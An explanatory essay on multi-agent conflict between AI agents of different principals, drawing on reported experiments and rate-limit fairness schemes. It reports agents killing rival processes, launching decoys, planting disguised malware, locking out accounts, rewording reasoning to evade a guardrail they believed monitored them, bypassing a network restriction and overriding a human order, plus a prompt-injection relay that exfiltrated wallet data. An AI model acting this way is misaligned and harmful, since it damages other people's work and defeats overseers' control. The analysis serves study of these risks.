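# How AI agents should treat agents that work for other people

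## What can one agent do to another owner's agent?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. It may write and run programs, fill in web forms, send email or buy things. Agents increasingly share servers, websites and markets with agents that work for other people and companies. In these shared places, one agent can slow another down, mislead it or shut it off. The ethics and rules for such encounters cover what an agent may do to agents it does not work for, and what it owes to the people those agents work for.

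### Two customers, one shop

Suppose two customers, Amal and Beth, each send a shopping agent to the same online shop to buy running shoes. An agent's *principal* is the person or organisation whose instructions it acts on, so Amal is the principal of one agent and Beth of the other. To Amal's agent, Beth's is *another owner's agent*. Amal's agent does not have to obey Beth's and has no authority over it. The shop is a *shared environment*, meaning a server, website, programming interface or market where agents of different principals act at the same time.

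An agent can have more than one principal. Anthropic lists three kinds for its Claude models: Anthropic itself, the businesses that build products on Claude (operators) and the end users. The forum post *Claude's constitution is an excellent guide for humans too* reproduces a passage from Anthropic's guidance for Claude that uses the term "non-principal AI agents" for agents outside this group. It isn't always clear whom an agent works for. MIT IDE's *How AI agents for commerce could shape future markets* distinguishes the "bring-your-own" agent, which a shopper controls and takes from site to site, from the "bowling-shoe" agent, which the platform lends to shoppers as a bowling alley lends shoes. If Beth uses the shop's own assistant, the assistant's supplier has strong reasons to put the shop's interests ahead of hers.

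A *process* is a program while it is running. An agent runs as one or more processes and often starts others, for instance to test code or watch a web page. Ending a process stops its work at once and loses anything unsaved. An account with *administrator rights* lets its holder do nearly anything on a machine, including ending other users' processes, changing their files and locking them out. An application programming interface, or *API*, lets programs send requests directly to a service. Amal's agent can use the shop's API to check whether size 42 is in stock without loading the shop's pages. Programs can send thousands of requests a minute, so services commonly set a *rate limit*, a cap on how many requests they accept in a given time. If all callers share one cap, every request from Amal's agent leaves fewer for Beth's.

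What one agent can do to another depends largely on where they meet. Amal's and Beth's agents probably run on different machines, so neither can end the other's process, but they can still crowd the shop's website or send each other messages. Two coding agents with administrator rights on one server can do much worse, and people do grant agents such rights. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week trial in which twenty researchers tried to break a small group of agents that had their own email accounts and storage. The agents had unrestricted use of the command line, in some cases with administrator rights.

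### Seven kinds of interference

*Obstructing* an agent means making its task slower, more expensive or less likely to succeed while the agent keeps running. *Disabling* it means stopping it from acting at all.

The most direct way to disable an agent is to end its process. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents with incompatible instructions for one server wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed competing processes. The agents also removed each other's access by disabling user accounts. An agent that loses access this way may still be intact, but it can no longer log in to the system where it has to do its task. Overwriting another agent's work requires only permission to edit the same files. If Beth's agent saves an old copy over a shared spreadsheet, it erases the rows that Amal's agent has added since that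 copy was made.

An agent can also use up capacity that others need. In a test scenario from *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026), a model writing a literature review shares an API with an older background process, and both fall under one rate limit of, for example, 60 requests a minute. The model uses so much of the allowance that the other process gets none. Making a service unusable for others by exhausting its capacity is called *denial of service*, even if nobody intended it. In the *Agents of Chaos* trial, a researcher knocked out an agent's email server with only about ten messages, each carrying a file of roughly 10 megabytes.

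Messages do a different kind of damage, because agents tend to act on what they read. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) reports a trial on an internal platform with over 100 agents. A tester sent one agent a message, disguised as a relay game, with instructions to fetch its principal's private wallet data, send the data back and pass the instructions on. All six agents in the test group complied, and the message kept circulating for more than twelve minutes. In *Agents of Chaos*, one agent emailed another to try to talk it into shutting down, after a researcher had planted instructions in a document that the first agent treated as its rulebook.

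An agent can also make a false report about a rival to a third party, such as a platform that suspends accounts after complaints. On the Microsoft platform, agents with low reputation scores lose access to certain tools. Finally, an agent can cut off something its rival depends on, without attacking the rival directly. *From Thinker to Society* (2026), a study of security in agent systems, describes a manager component that hands out tasks. An attacker who slows that component with queries designed to take a lot of computation makes every agent that depends on it wait, and the whole network's output can fall to zero.

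| Kind of interference | Obstructs or disables? | How it could happen by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Ending its process | Disables | A clean-up script ends every process it does not recognise |
| Removing its access | Disables | An agent tidying up security deletes an account that looks unused |
| Overwriting its work | Obstructs | Two agents save different versions of one file |
| Using up shared capacity | Obstructs; disables if the service stops answering | An agent repeats a request too often |
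| Sending false or hostile messages | Usually obstructs; disables if the target shuts itself down | An agent passes on an error or a trick that it took for genuine |
| Reporting it falsely to a platform | Obstructs; disables if the platform suspends it | An agent mistakes heavy but permitted use for an attack |
| Cutting off something it depends on | Either | An agent switches off a database that it believes nobody else uses |

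### Purpose, side effect and competition

Each kind of damage in the table can also happen innocently. So Beth and the shop cannot tell from the damage alone whether Amal's agent did anything wrong, or what kind of wrong it did.

Amal's and Beth's agents are both trying to buy the last pair of shoes in their owners' size. If Amal's agent ties up Beth's agent with bogus messages until the sale has gone through, that is *sabotage*, which means gaining by damaging a rival's ability to perform rather than by performing better oneself. If Amal's agent checks the stock thirty times a second and slows the site so badly that Beth's agent gives up, the harm is a side effect. Amal's agent gained nothing from Beth's trouble and may not have known that Beth's agent existed. If Amal's agent simply found the shoes sooner, Beth still misses out, but through ordinary competition.

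Somebody must lose when there is only one pair on the shelf, so who lost cannot separate these cases. A more helpful test is whether Beth's agent could still search, choose and pay right up to the end. If it could, Beth lost a contest. If it could not, the next question is whether Amal's agent needed that damage for its plan to work. A saboteur needs the damage, whereas an agent that merely polls too often would have done as well, perhaps better, if nobody else had suffered.

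Side effects can be large even when no agent is hostile. Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other means of coordinating. The agents set up programs that polled the system thirty times a second to get their jobs through. In one run, the agents waiting in the queue flooded the system with 2.4 million job requests, of which it accepted 117.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is also a good example of competition without interference. Claude agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 employees, and no human stepped in while they haggled. The market whose trades the company honoured produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel runs, the company assigned some people a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and others a weaker one, Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike for $38. Across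 items that sold at least twice, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average. People with the weaker model did worse, and most didn't notice. Someone could think this unfair and worry about its effect in a larger economy, but nobody had interfered with their agents.

The hard cases fall between side effects and deliberate harm. An agent may overuse a shared API without knowing that it is depriving somebody else's program of access, then find out and carry on. It doesn't need the other program to fail, but it is now knowingly causing harm. In the literature-review scenario, the model also persuades its overseer that the overuse is just rigorous scholarship. An agent may also mistake a side effect for an attack and retaliate. In Anthropic's server experiment, the agents quickly assumed that the others were impeding them on purpose.

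These differences affect how to word a *non-interference norm*, a rule that an agent must not obstruct or disable other owners' agents by wrongful means, outside stated exceptions. Without the phrase "by wrongful means", the rule would forbid Amal's agent from sending any request that delayed Beth's agent by a millisecond. A rule against deliberate sabotage alone would not cover the flooded queue.

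Two existing classifications take a somewhat different approach and sort risks by cause. In a 2025 essay for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Vincent Boulanin, Alexander Blanchard and Diego Lopes da Silva distinguish malicious use of agent interactions, accidental harm from failed communication or coordination, and trouble caused by agents' conflicting goals. They call for behavioural norms between agents, a kind of "social contract". *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes *miscoordination*, a failure to cooperate among agents that share a goal, from *conflict*, a failure to cooperate among agents whose goals differ. Neither classification has a separate category for fair competition, in which agents' goals conflict but nothing has gone wrong.

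Making agents more obedient to their owners would not remove the problem. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) point out in *Guardrails Between Agents* that even agents perfectly aligned with their owners will clash when the owners want different things, as a buyer and a seller do. Amal's agent could harm Beth while doing exactly what Amal wants.

### Whose interests are at stake

Ending an agent's process most obviously harms its principal. Beth loses the shoes, the hours of work her agent had already done, and perhaps money. The relay message in Microsoft's trial set off more than 100 calls to language models. Microsoft Research notes that the bill went to the victims' principals, whose agents may have had no budget left for their assigned work. Others can be harmed too, such as a shop whose site stops responding.

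None of this depends on whether an agent can suffer or has any moral standing. Locking Beth's agent out wrongs Beth in roughly the way that jamming her telephone would. Shapira and colleagues similarly make no claims about their agents' inner experience or moral agency, and use "responsibility" to mean the accountability of people and institutions. If some agents turn out to matter morally, that would be another reason for restraint.

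The harm to an agent's principal is also a rough measure of how bad an interference is. By that measure, disabling an agent is not always worse than other interference. Killing a process that restarts in a second, with its work saved, may do Beth no harm she would notice. Quietly overwriting a month of her accounts is far worse, even though her agent keeps running.

### Where agents of different owners already meet

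Shops are one such place. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada have set up accounts for Muse, the personal agent Meta launched in late summer 2026, according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026). *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports figures from the security firm HUMAN for the websites it protects. Agent traffic in October was 2.6 times its September level, and 85% of the requests went to product and search pages. Only 1.9% reached a checkout, so agents are mostly browsing. *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* (Angelo, 2026) reports that another security firm, Cheq, recorded a hundredfold increase in agent traffic over 45 days, but that agents remain a small part of total traffic.

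Agents also meet outside storefronts. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that, according to the payments company Stripe, 70% of the commands that fetch data through its API come from agents. Agents of different users also come into contact through email and the code-sharing site GitHub. Moltbook, a social network only for agents, registered 2.6 million of them in its first weeks.

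These figures count visits and accounts, not how often one agent got in another's way, and a shop with ample capacity can serve thousands of agents without any of them noticing the rest. There is still some reason to expect crowding. Meta and OpenAI together sent 89% of the agent requests in HUMAN's October count, so Amal's agent and Beth's may well run on the same model, and agents on the same model tend to do the same thing at the same time. When Anthropic started 30 such agents at once on a programming project, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. Anthropic expects more variety in real use, where agents have different histories and different makers, but still much less than among people in the same situation.

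## What have agents done when their tasks collided?

In 2026 Anthropic published two detailed accounts of its Claude agents getting in each other's way. One describes an accident during the company's internal use of a new model, and the other describes an experiment the company designed to make agents clash. Nobody told the agents to attack each other in either case.

### An accident among agents doing maths

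Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 reports that agents killed each other's processes during the company's in-house use of Mythos 5 before its release. An automated system found this and other worrying behaviour when it searched the records of most of this internal traffic, including test runs. A *system card* is a developer's published report on a model's tests and behaviour. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners in June 2026, and released Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, to the general public.

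The agents' job was to solve maths problems. A fault in the software that launched them put some of them in the same working directory, where they shared files, utilities and API rate limits. In what Anthropic calls a "multiagent turf war", many of them killed the agents sharing their directory and tried to avoid being killed themselves. Some started new processes under disguised names, launched what they called "decoy" processes, or wrote background scripts that killed duplicate processes.

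These agents only had to share a workspace and an allowance. Their tasks didn't set them against each other, since one agent's solution to a maths problem doesn't spoil another's. The scripts targeting "duplicate" processes suggest that some agents may have mistaken their neighbours' processes for stray copies of their own. A careful programmer would also clear away stray copies, but this mistake wouldn't explain the decoys.

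The agents also wrongly concluded that a guardrail was scanning their reasoning for certain keywords and ending their processes when it found one. They responded with what they called a "disguised vocabulary". This is arguably more worrying than the decoys, because an agent that believes its overseers are stopping it, and rewords its reasoning to get past them, is trying to evade oversight even if the guardrail is imaginary. Anthropic reports that its monitoring found no overtly malicious actions and no "long-horizon" strategic evasion of oversight. That wording doesn't rule out improvised, short-lived evasion, which seems a fair description of the disguised vocabulary.

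Anthropic observed only one such incident, though it involved many agents. The card's figure of less than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses from the model) covers a wider group of behaviours, such as getting round restrictions. Anthropic describes the turf war as rarer than that but gives no percentage for it. A percentage of completions would be a poor guide anyway, because it would include agents working alone, which have no other agent to attack. It would be more useful to know how often agents attacked when they shared a workspace. One faulty set-up that produced many attackers isn't enough to estimate that rate, but it gives no reason to think the rate is tiny.

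Some other findings in that group seem to show the same habit in different settings. One agent got round a network restriction after noting in its reasoning that this could count as evading security controls. Another took a supervising agent's instruction as approval to edit a running job, although both agents had acknowledged a human's order to leave that job alone. In each case the agent was pursuing its user's goal and treated whatever stood in the way as something to get past. Another agent that uses up the rate limit is also in the way. On this reading, too much persistence was enough to make the maths agents start killing other agents, even without any hostility towards them.

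### Three agents and one backend

The server experiment in Anthropic's August study put agents in a conflict that they couldn't avoid by sharing more considerately. The company says it got the idea for the test from behaviour it had seen in real-world deployment. The maths incident may have been one source, although Anthropic doesn't connect the two.

In an Anthropic experiment, three copies of the same model each worked on a separate virtual machine, which is a simulated computer. A fourth virtual machine held a Python *backend*, the part of an application that runs on a server. Each copy had orders to migrate the backend to a different programming language, one to Rust, one to Go and one to TypeScript. All three had administrator rights on the fourth machine, and at first none knew that the others existed. Anthropic watched each group for four hours and ran 120 episodes for each model.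 The models included the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 and the newer Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.

The agents found out about each other through their work. An agent that deployed its own version could later find a different one running. One Mythos Preview agent called this prospect an "infinite deploy war" in its reasoning.

At that point, each agent could have guessed, correctly, that another had received a different order for the same backend. Instead, all the models Anthropic tested quickly assumed that the others were impeding them on purpose. This mistake tends to become true, because an agent that wrongly suspects sabotage and retaliates gives its rival real evidence of sabotage, and each is then right to suspect the other.

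The agents then began to sabotage their rivals' work while protecting their own. Besides the disabled accounts and process-killing scripts, Anthropic describes increasingly aggressive malware that copied itself, which makes such code hard to remove. Some agents planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work, so a victim that retaliated against the apparent culprit would harm an agent that had done nothing.

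Agents also used disguise defensively. An Opus 4.6 agent working on the Rust version planned to make it identify itself as the TypeScript version, so that the TypeScript agent's watchdog program would leave it alone. An Opus 4.8 agent disguised its process-killing program as a system health monitor.

Some agents recognized that what they were considering could harm people. The Mythos Preview agent that feared an endless war thought about removing the other users' administrator rights or changing their login keys. It called this very aggressive and "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed that against the risk that constant redeployment would make the live system unusable. Even after acknowledging that there might be people behind the rival accounts, it still had an argument for locking them out as the lesser evil. That argument is incomplete, because an agent that thinks a deployment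 war is ruining the system can at least stop taking part in it.

### Force, passivity, truce or no settlement

Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four kinds. A run ended by *force* when one agent shut the others out, for example by locking their accounts or blocking their logins. It ended in *passivity* when all but one agent refused to go on. It ended in a *truce* when all three agreed to a resolution, such as standing down. The remaining runs were still unsettled when the four hours were up.

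| Model | How its runs ended | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Most by force or not at all | Dozens of runs still open after four hours |
| Opus 4.8 | Some in truces with written apologies | Mostly within two hours |
| Mythos Preview | Some in a truce after one agent had first won by force | Mostly within two hours |
| Mythos 5 | 98% in a truce, some of them after one agent had first won by force | Mostly within two hours |

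Mythos 5's 98% rate represents about 118 of 120 runs. With that many runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 94% to over 99%, so chance does not explain the gap between Mythos 5 and the older models.

The agents had no ready-made channel for negotiating a truce, so they left messages in text files and in the notes that programmers attach to code changes. In the successful runs, they realised that the others had conflicting orders and were not simply hostile. Many then apologised, removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to intervene. An Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had "behaved badly" by running a disguised background program.

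The truce rate measures only how runs ended, though. Anthropic notes that the Mythos models often locked the other agents out before resolving the conflict productively. If the winner later restored access and all three agents came to terms, the run counted as a truce, though a user whose agent had temporarily lost access might not call that peaceful. The lockout may also affect the terms, since an agent that has just shown it can shut the others out negotiates from a strong position.

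Anthropic concludes that carrying out tasks and coordinating are separate skills, and that more capable models can resort to force more quickly. It suspects that the good outcomes came from two abilities. One is thinking about what other agents want and how they will react, which Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do. The other is the judgement to stop and defer to a human, or otherwise resolve the conflict, when the situation is ambiguous. This explanation is plausible but untested, because Anthropic compared whole models, which differ in many ways at once.

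An agent that gives up probably doesn't harm the server, but it can harm its user. If two agents give up and the third carries on, the most stubborn agent gets its way, and it may also have been the most aggressive. The other two users lose just as surely as if that agent had locked their agents out.

### The tournament

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents proposed comparing the application's performance in each of the three languages, ran the comparison and kept the best-performing version. The Go and TypeScript agents gracefully conceded the codebase to the Rust agent and gave up the migrations their users had ordered.

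Settling the fight this way stops the damage and gives all three agents a result they can check. But the Rust agent was not a neutral organiser. It noted in its reasoning that Rust would probably win, called the proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled", and reminded itself not to look as though it was shopping for favourable metrics. Rust has a reputation for fast programs, so choosing speed as the measure favoured it even if all three agents then ran the contest honestly. A test of how easily the company's own programmers could read and maintain the code might have had a different winner.

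*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the study, argues that the truce succeeded but the delegation failed, because the right to decide whether the work was acceptable passed from the users to the group of agents. Smoother communication between agents, it says, only makes that easier. The commentary adds that settling on one language before work began would have prevented the whole conflict.

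The three orders could not all be carried out, so two users would have been disappointed even if a human had decided. But one can think the losing agents were right to give way and still object that nobody consulted their users. Each user had named a language, and nothing in Anthropic's description suggests that any of them had asked for the fastest one, which is how the contest was decided. A person who knew why each user wanted a particular language might have chosen differently, and the losing users could have argued their case or asked for a separate copy of the backend.

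Anthropic describes the agreement as a "self-negotiated commitment device", meaning that the agents bound themselves in advance. It worked because the losers accepted the result. It also held partly because the agents did not first ask their users for approval. Any of the three users could have refused, and then there might have been no tournament.

### Did the agents hide what they had done?

VentureBeat's *Three Claude agents given conflicting orders sabotaged each other* also claims in its headline that the agents "didn't tell users what they'd done". Anthropic's account of the experiment does not support this, because it does not describe what the agents reported to their users at the end of a run. In many of the runs that ended well, the agents wrote apologies in the project's records and asked for a human to step in. A note in a shared codebase is not the same as a message to the user,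 but it suggests that those agents were not trying to hide what they had done. The claim could still be true of runs that ended in a lockout or did not end at all.

VentureBeat's summary also mentions independent evaluations in which models concealed harmful reasoning. Those were different tests, so they may show that models can do this, but not that these agents did.

Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026) is closer to the original but blurs a similar point. It reports that the models tried to "hide their bad behavior", citing the fake health monitor. The Opus 4.8 agent's reasoning shows that it chose the name so that a rival agent trying to find and kill the program would miss it. The difference may be small in practice, because a human administrator checking the list of running programs would see the same false name. Machine also describes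 the agent's apology as a note to its creator, but Anthropic does not identify the intended reader. Finally, it says the fighting started within four hours of the agents noticing one another, but four hours was the length of an entire run.

The maths incident provides better evidence of agents hiding from overseers. The agents changed their vocabulary to get past a guardrail that they believed was reading their reasoning. Anthropic does not report what they told the people who had set the problems. It did check what Mythos 5 told users about a different behaviour, writing scripts that got round a missing permission and then deleted themselves. It found no examples that the model had hidden from the user, and in one case the agent explained the workaround in its final message. The same check on the migration runs would settle VentureBeat's claim.

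### Would agents of different owners do the same?

One laboratory ran all of these agents, and the agents in each group were copies of a single model. We must therefore partly infer whether they would treat a stranger's agent the same way.

There is good reason to think they might. When the fighting started, the migration agents didn't reliably know whom their rivals worked for, and they treated them as hostile before finding out. An agent that kills processes in its way without identifying them can't make an exception for Beth's. Jeremiah Fowler, a researcher at Black Hills Information Security, says in TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* that two separate agents could cause a security incident simply because neither understands the other's intent or authority.

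A sceptic can object that the researchers created the conflict themselves by giving the agents contradictory orders and administrator rights. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* observes that these two conditions rarely occur together in normal use. The essay likens the experiment to a stress test and warns against using the 98% figure to estimate what happens in live systems. Seemant Sehgal of the security company BreachLock told TechRadar that conflict is foreseeable when autonomous systems have competing objectives and the means to act.

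The warning about frequency is right, because a test in which every run contains a conflict cannot show how often conflicts arise. But the set-up doesn't explain everything. All the models had the same orders and rights, yet most runs with the older models ended by force or stayed unsettled, while nearly all of Mythos 5's ended in a truce. Differences between the models therefore mattered a lot. The maths agents also attacked each other, even though their tasks were perfectly compatible.

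Another test from Anthropic's August study suggests that it may matter whether agents know about each other from the start. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game together. Each had its own virtual machine, and they shared a forum and a store of code. Their work collided constantly. In the 80-agent groups, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 proposed code changes and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but few made it into the game because the proposals often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided the problem by rarely editing each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared code and got most of its changes accepted. The games were bad, but Anthropic reports no killed processes or lockouts. These agents had a common goal, knew they had colleagues and could talk to them, none of which was true of the migration agents at the start. The two tests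 differ in so many ways that they cannot show which difference prevented attacks. Lack of communication does not always lead to attacks, since agents in the same study's job-queue test could not communicate and flooded the system without attacking anyone.

The agents in the migration experiment had administrator rights, so the findings apply less well to strangers such as Amal's and Beth's shopping agents, which have no such rights over each other's machines. Shapira and colleagues gave every agent in their trial an owner and a dedicated virtual machine, and this separation removes the most direct way for one agent to kill another. The migration experiment is closer to what might happen inside one company when two teams with administrator rights each send an agent to the same server. Those teams are different principals, so the experiment is still relevant to agents with different owners,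 but mainly when the owners already share a system.

The effect of the agents being copies is less clear. Copies may find a truce easier, because a proposal that seems fair to one is likely to seem fair to the others. But copies can also settle on the same bad strategy. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the others, but all do worse if everyone betrays. Even though the agents could communicate, they all betrayed each other at the same time and wrecked their overall scores.

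A truce also needs every agent's consent, while a single agent can cause a lockout. Suppose Amal's agent always accepts a reasonable truce and Beth's never does. Three copies of Amal's agent would reach a truce in every test, and three copies of Beth's would never reach one. A group that mixed the two would never reach one either, because Beth's agent would always refuse. Mythos 5's 98% result comes from tests with copies of itself, so it does not predict how the model would do against an Opus 4.6 agent that keeps escalating, or against another company's agent.

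*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four simulated settings where agents had to share something, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests, some made unsupported claims about other people, and some teams stalled as they grew. These failures were milder than killing processes but still left users worse off, and they varied considerably with the model and the setting. Because the users were simulated, the study doesn't show how often real people's agents behave this way. It does show that problems between agents with different users are not confined to Claude, or to a server where everyone has administrator rights.

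The migration agents often asked for a human to step in, but that would also work differently between agents with different owners. Inside one company, a manager who reads the request can pick a language and tell the other two agents to stop. If Amal's and Beth's agents clash in the shop, each can call its own principal, but each principal can instruct only their own agent. Unless Amal and Beth agree, the agents have to ask whoever runs the shop.

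## How much of a shared resource may an agent take?

Agents can shut each other out without locking an account or killing a process. In the run that flooded Anthropic's job queue, the system accepted only about one request in every 20,500. If it had picked requests at random, a newcomer sending one request a minute would have waited two weeks, on average, to get one job accepted.

The flood didn't help the agents as a group either, because extra requests could change which agent got a job but couldn't create more bandwidth. Each agent still had a reason to join in. When requests are picked at random, an agent that doubles its requests roughly doubles its chances. Once every agent has doubled, each has the same chance as before and the system carries twice the load.

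### Why copies of one model crowd together

Pile-ups are more likely when the agents are copies of one model, because copies tend to act alike. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) measured the losses this can cause in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*. Each agent had one job and could send it to either of two simulated servers. In the final round, nine agents still had unfinished jobs. Server A could complete six and server B two, so the group could have finished eight. An outdated status report listed A as down, but the agents also saw a record of a job that A had just completed.

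Four of the five models sent all or nearly all of their requests to A. About six jobs got done, and B stood idle. The fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, used both servers but sent more requests to the smaller one, and finished 4.88 jobs on average.

Greed doesn't explain this. If eight agents choose A, the ninth has a six-in-nine chance of a place there and a certain place at B, so a selfish agent that foresaw the crowd would have chosen B. Not knowing about the crowd doesn't fully explain it either, because every copy of Claude Haiku 5.5 kept choosing A even when the researchers told it that nine agents were still active.

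Making the agents differ from each other did help. The researchers gave each agent a number without saying how to use it. GPT-6.1 Sol finished 7.25 jobs on average when each agent in the group had a different number, compared with 6.00 without numbers. When all nine agents had the same number, the average was only 5.12, because they all reacted to the number in the same way. Gemini also did best with different numbers, but Haiku ignored them and GPT-6 Luna barely responded to them.

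Crowding did harm only when capacity was scarce. With six jobs left instead of nine, or with one extra round to finish the jobs, sending everything to A did no harm.

### Slowing down when a service is full

A web server can turn away excess requests with the standard reply "429 Too Many Requests", defined in *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012). The reply can include a waiting time. In their example, a site allows each logged-in user 50 requests an hour and sets a wait of 3,600 seconds. A server under heavy load may not reply at all, because replying also uses capacity. An agent that gets no reply should therefore consider that the service may be overloaded before it tries again.

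Ideally, agents would know the limit before they hit it. Polli, Martinez and Miller (2026) published a draft standard, *RateLimit header fields for HTTP*, that lets a server include its limits in ordinary replies, for instance that 50 requests remain for the next 30 seconds. Under the draft, clients should not exceed the stated quota, but nothing in it prevents them from doing so. A client may also use the whole quota at once and then wait. That is harmless if the quota is the client's own, but if the quota is shared, the other clients have nothing left until the next period.

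When a server gives no waiting time, the agent has to choose one. Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* calls retries "selfish", because a client that retries uses more of the server's time to improve its own chances. Amazon's usual remedy is *exponential backoff*, in which the wait grows by a fixed factor after each failure. An agent might wait one second, then two, four and eight, up to a maximum. It should also give up after a set number of tries. Otherwise, in a long outage, every client keeps retrying at the maximum interval.

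Backoff alone doesn't help much if all the agents failed at the same moment. A hundred agents that a shop turns away at noon will all return one second later, fail together, and all return two seconds after that. Adding *jitter*, a random variation in the wait, spreads out their returns. An agent due to wait up to eight seconds might pick any moment within those eight. Agents built on the same model probably need jitter more than most programs do, since they are likely to write similar timers. When Amazon's engineers worked with clients to vary the timing of regular jobs, they found that the same work needed less server capacity.

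Retries also multiply when a request passes through several services. If each of five layers tries three times, one customer request can become 3⁵ = 243 requests to the database at the bottom. An agent that reruns a failed tool adds a sixth layer, and three tries there would bring the total to 729.

Amazon's current client libraries use backoff with jitter by default and limit retries, according to AWS's *Retry behavior*. An agent that reaches a service through such a library gets both automatically, but one that writes its own polling program, as the agents in the job-queue test did, has to add them itself.

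### How repeated cuts even out the shares

Backing off protects the service but doesn't necessarily divide the capacity fairly. In *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance*, Chiu and Jain (1989) studied how users of a network could reach fair shares when the only information they receive is whether the network is overloaded. Under *additive increase with multiplicative decrease*, each user adds a fixed amount to its load while there is room and cuts its load by a fixed proportion when there isn't.

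Suppose a shop can handle 100 requests a minute, and Amal's agent sends 80 while Beth's sends 10. Both agents add five, so they send 85 and 15 and reach the shop's limit. Both then halve their rates, to 42.5 and 7.5. This cuts the gap between them from 70 to 35, and the gap halves again each time both agents halve their rates.

| Stage | Amal's agent | Beth's agent | Gap | Fairness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
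| Start | 80 | 10 | 70 | 0.62 |
| Capacity full | 85 | 15 | 70 | 0.67 |
| After halving | 42.5 | 7.5 | 35 | 0.67 |
| Full again | 67.5 | 32.5 | 35 | 0.89 |
| After halving | 33.75 | 16.25 | 17.5 | 0.89 |
| Full a third time | 58.75 | 41.25 | 17.5 | 0.97 |

The last column uses a fairness index that Chiu and Jain adopt. The index is the square of the total of all shares, divided by the product of the number of users and the sum of the squared shares. It equals 1 when all shares are equal and 1/n when one of n users has everything.

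Halving both loads narrows the gap between the agents, though it may seem harsh on Beth's, which was using so little. At the first cut, Amal's agent gives up 42.5 requests a minute and Beth's only 7.5, and afterwards both grow at the same speed. If both had cut the same amount, the gap would have stayed at 70 requests a minute. If both had grown by the same percentage, Amal's agent would always have had eight times as much as Beth's.

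Chiu and Jain assume that the users cooperate. Suppose Amal's agent increases its use when there is room but never cuts it. After the first overload it still has 85, while Beth's has dropped to 7.5. They grow to 88.75 and 11.25, the service is full again, and Beth's agent halves its use to about 5.6. Each round, Beth's agent gives up capacity and Amal's takes part of it. When only some agents follow the rule, the ones that don't end up with more, so a service can't rely on it among strangers and has to enforce the shares itself.

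### Dividing capacity by rule

The simplest rules for a service to enforce are serving requests in order of arrival and giving every user a fixed cap. *Equinox* (2025), a paper on scheduling for shared language-model servers, describes how serving in order of arrival can starve some users of service and how fixed caps waste capacity.

*Max-min fairness* avoids both problems. A division is max-min fair if nobody can get more without taking from somebody who has the same amount or less. Suppose a service can handle 600 requests a minute and three agents want 100, 300 and 500. The service raises all three shares together until each has 100. The first agent now has all it wants, and 300 requests remain. The other two split those equally, so the final shares are 100, 250 and 250. Fixed caps of 200 each would have left 100 requests unused.

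This rule also gives agents little reason to exaggerate. If the third agent claims to need 1,000, it still gets 250. Under a rule that divides capacity in proportion to demand, the same lie would raise its share from about 333 to about 429.

An agent can still cheat by opening more accounts. Suppose the third agent splits itself into two accounts that each ask for 250. The service now counts four users, and max-min fairness gives 100 to the first agent and about 167 to each of the other three accounts. The third agent gets about 333 in total, and the second drops from 250 to 167 although it did nothing wrong. The 429 reply doesn't prevent this, because Nottingham and Fielding let each server decide how to identify users. To stop it, a service needs some proof of who is behind each account.

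Agents that start helper agents raise a similar problem. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (Lee, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives each task one share, which the task's helpers must split. A user who starts ten helpers for one task gets no more than a user who starts one, although ten separate tasks would still get ten shares.

They also argue that a service that treats each request fairly can still treat an agent unfairly, because an agent makes many requests in sequence and the delays add up. They measure *slowdown*, the time an agent's model requests take on a shared system, including waiting, divided by the time they would take if the agent had the system to itself. If the requests would take ten minutes alone and take thirty on the shared system, the slowdown is 3. That is fair if three agents are sharing one server equally. An agent with a slowdown of 6 on the same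 server has received half its fair share.

The Duru system gives priority to agents that have fallen behind their fair share. It reduced near-worst-case slowdown, adjusted for how busy the system was, by about 44% on average. Its total output ranged from 8% below to 27% above that of existing systems.

But equal shares don't always make sense. If three jobs each need 300 units to produce anything and only 600 are available, giving each job 200 finishes none of them, whereas two could finish if the third waited. Max-min fairness also ignores urgency, so an agent booking a medical appointment gets no priority over one ordering shoes. In such cases the agents, or someone with authority over them, have to decide whose work goes first.

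### One agent each, or one for everyone?

*Worse Together*, by Paliskara and colleagues, shows how badly agents can handle that decision. The researchers built 77 scenarios across their four settings and compared three arrangements: a single agent for everyone, which they call the coordinator; one agent per user, with messages allowed between agents; and one agent per user, with no direct messages. They normally ran each scenario 20 times per arrangement. The table compares the first two arrangements for the two Claude models.

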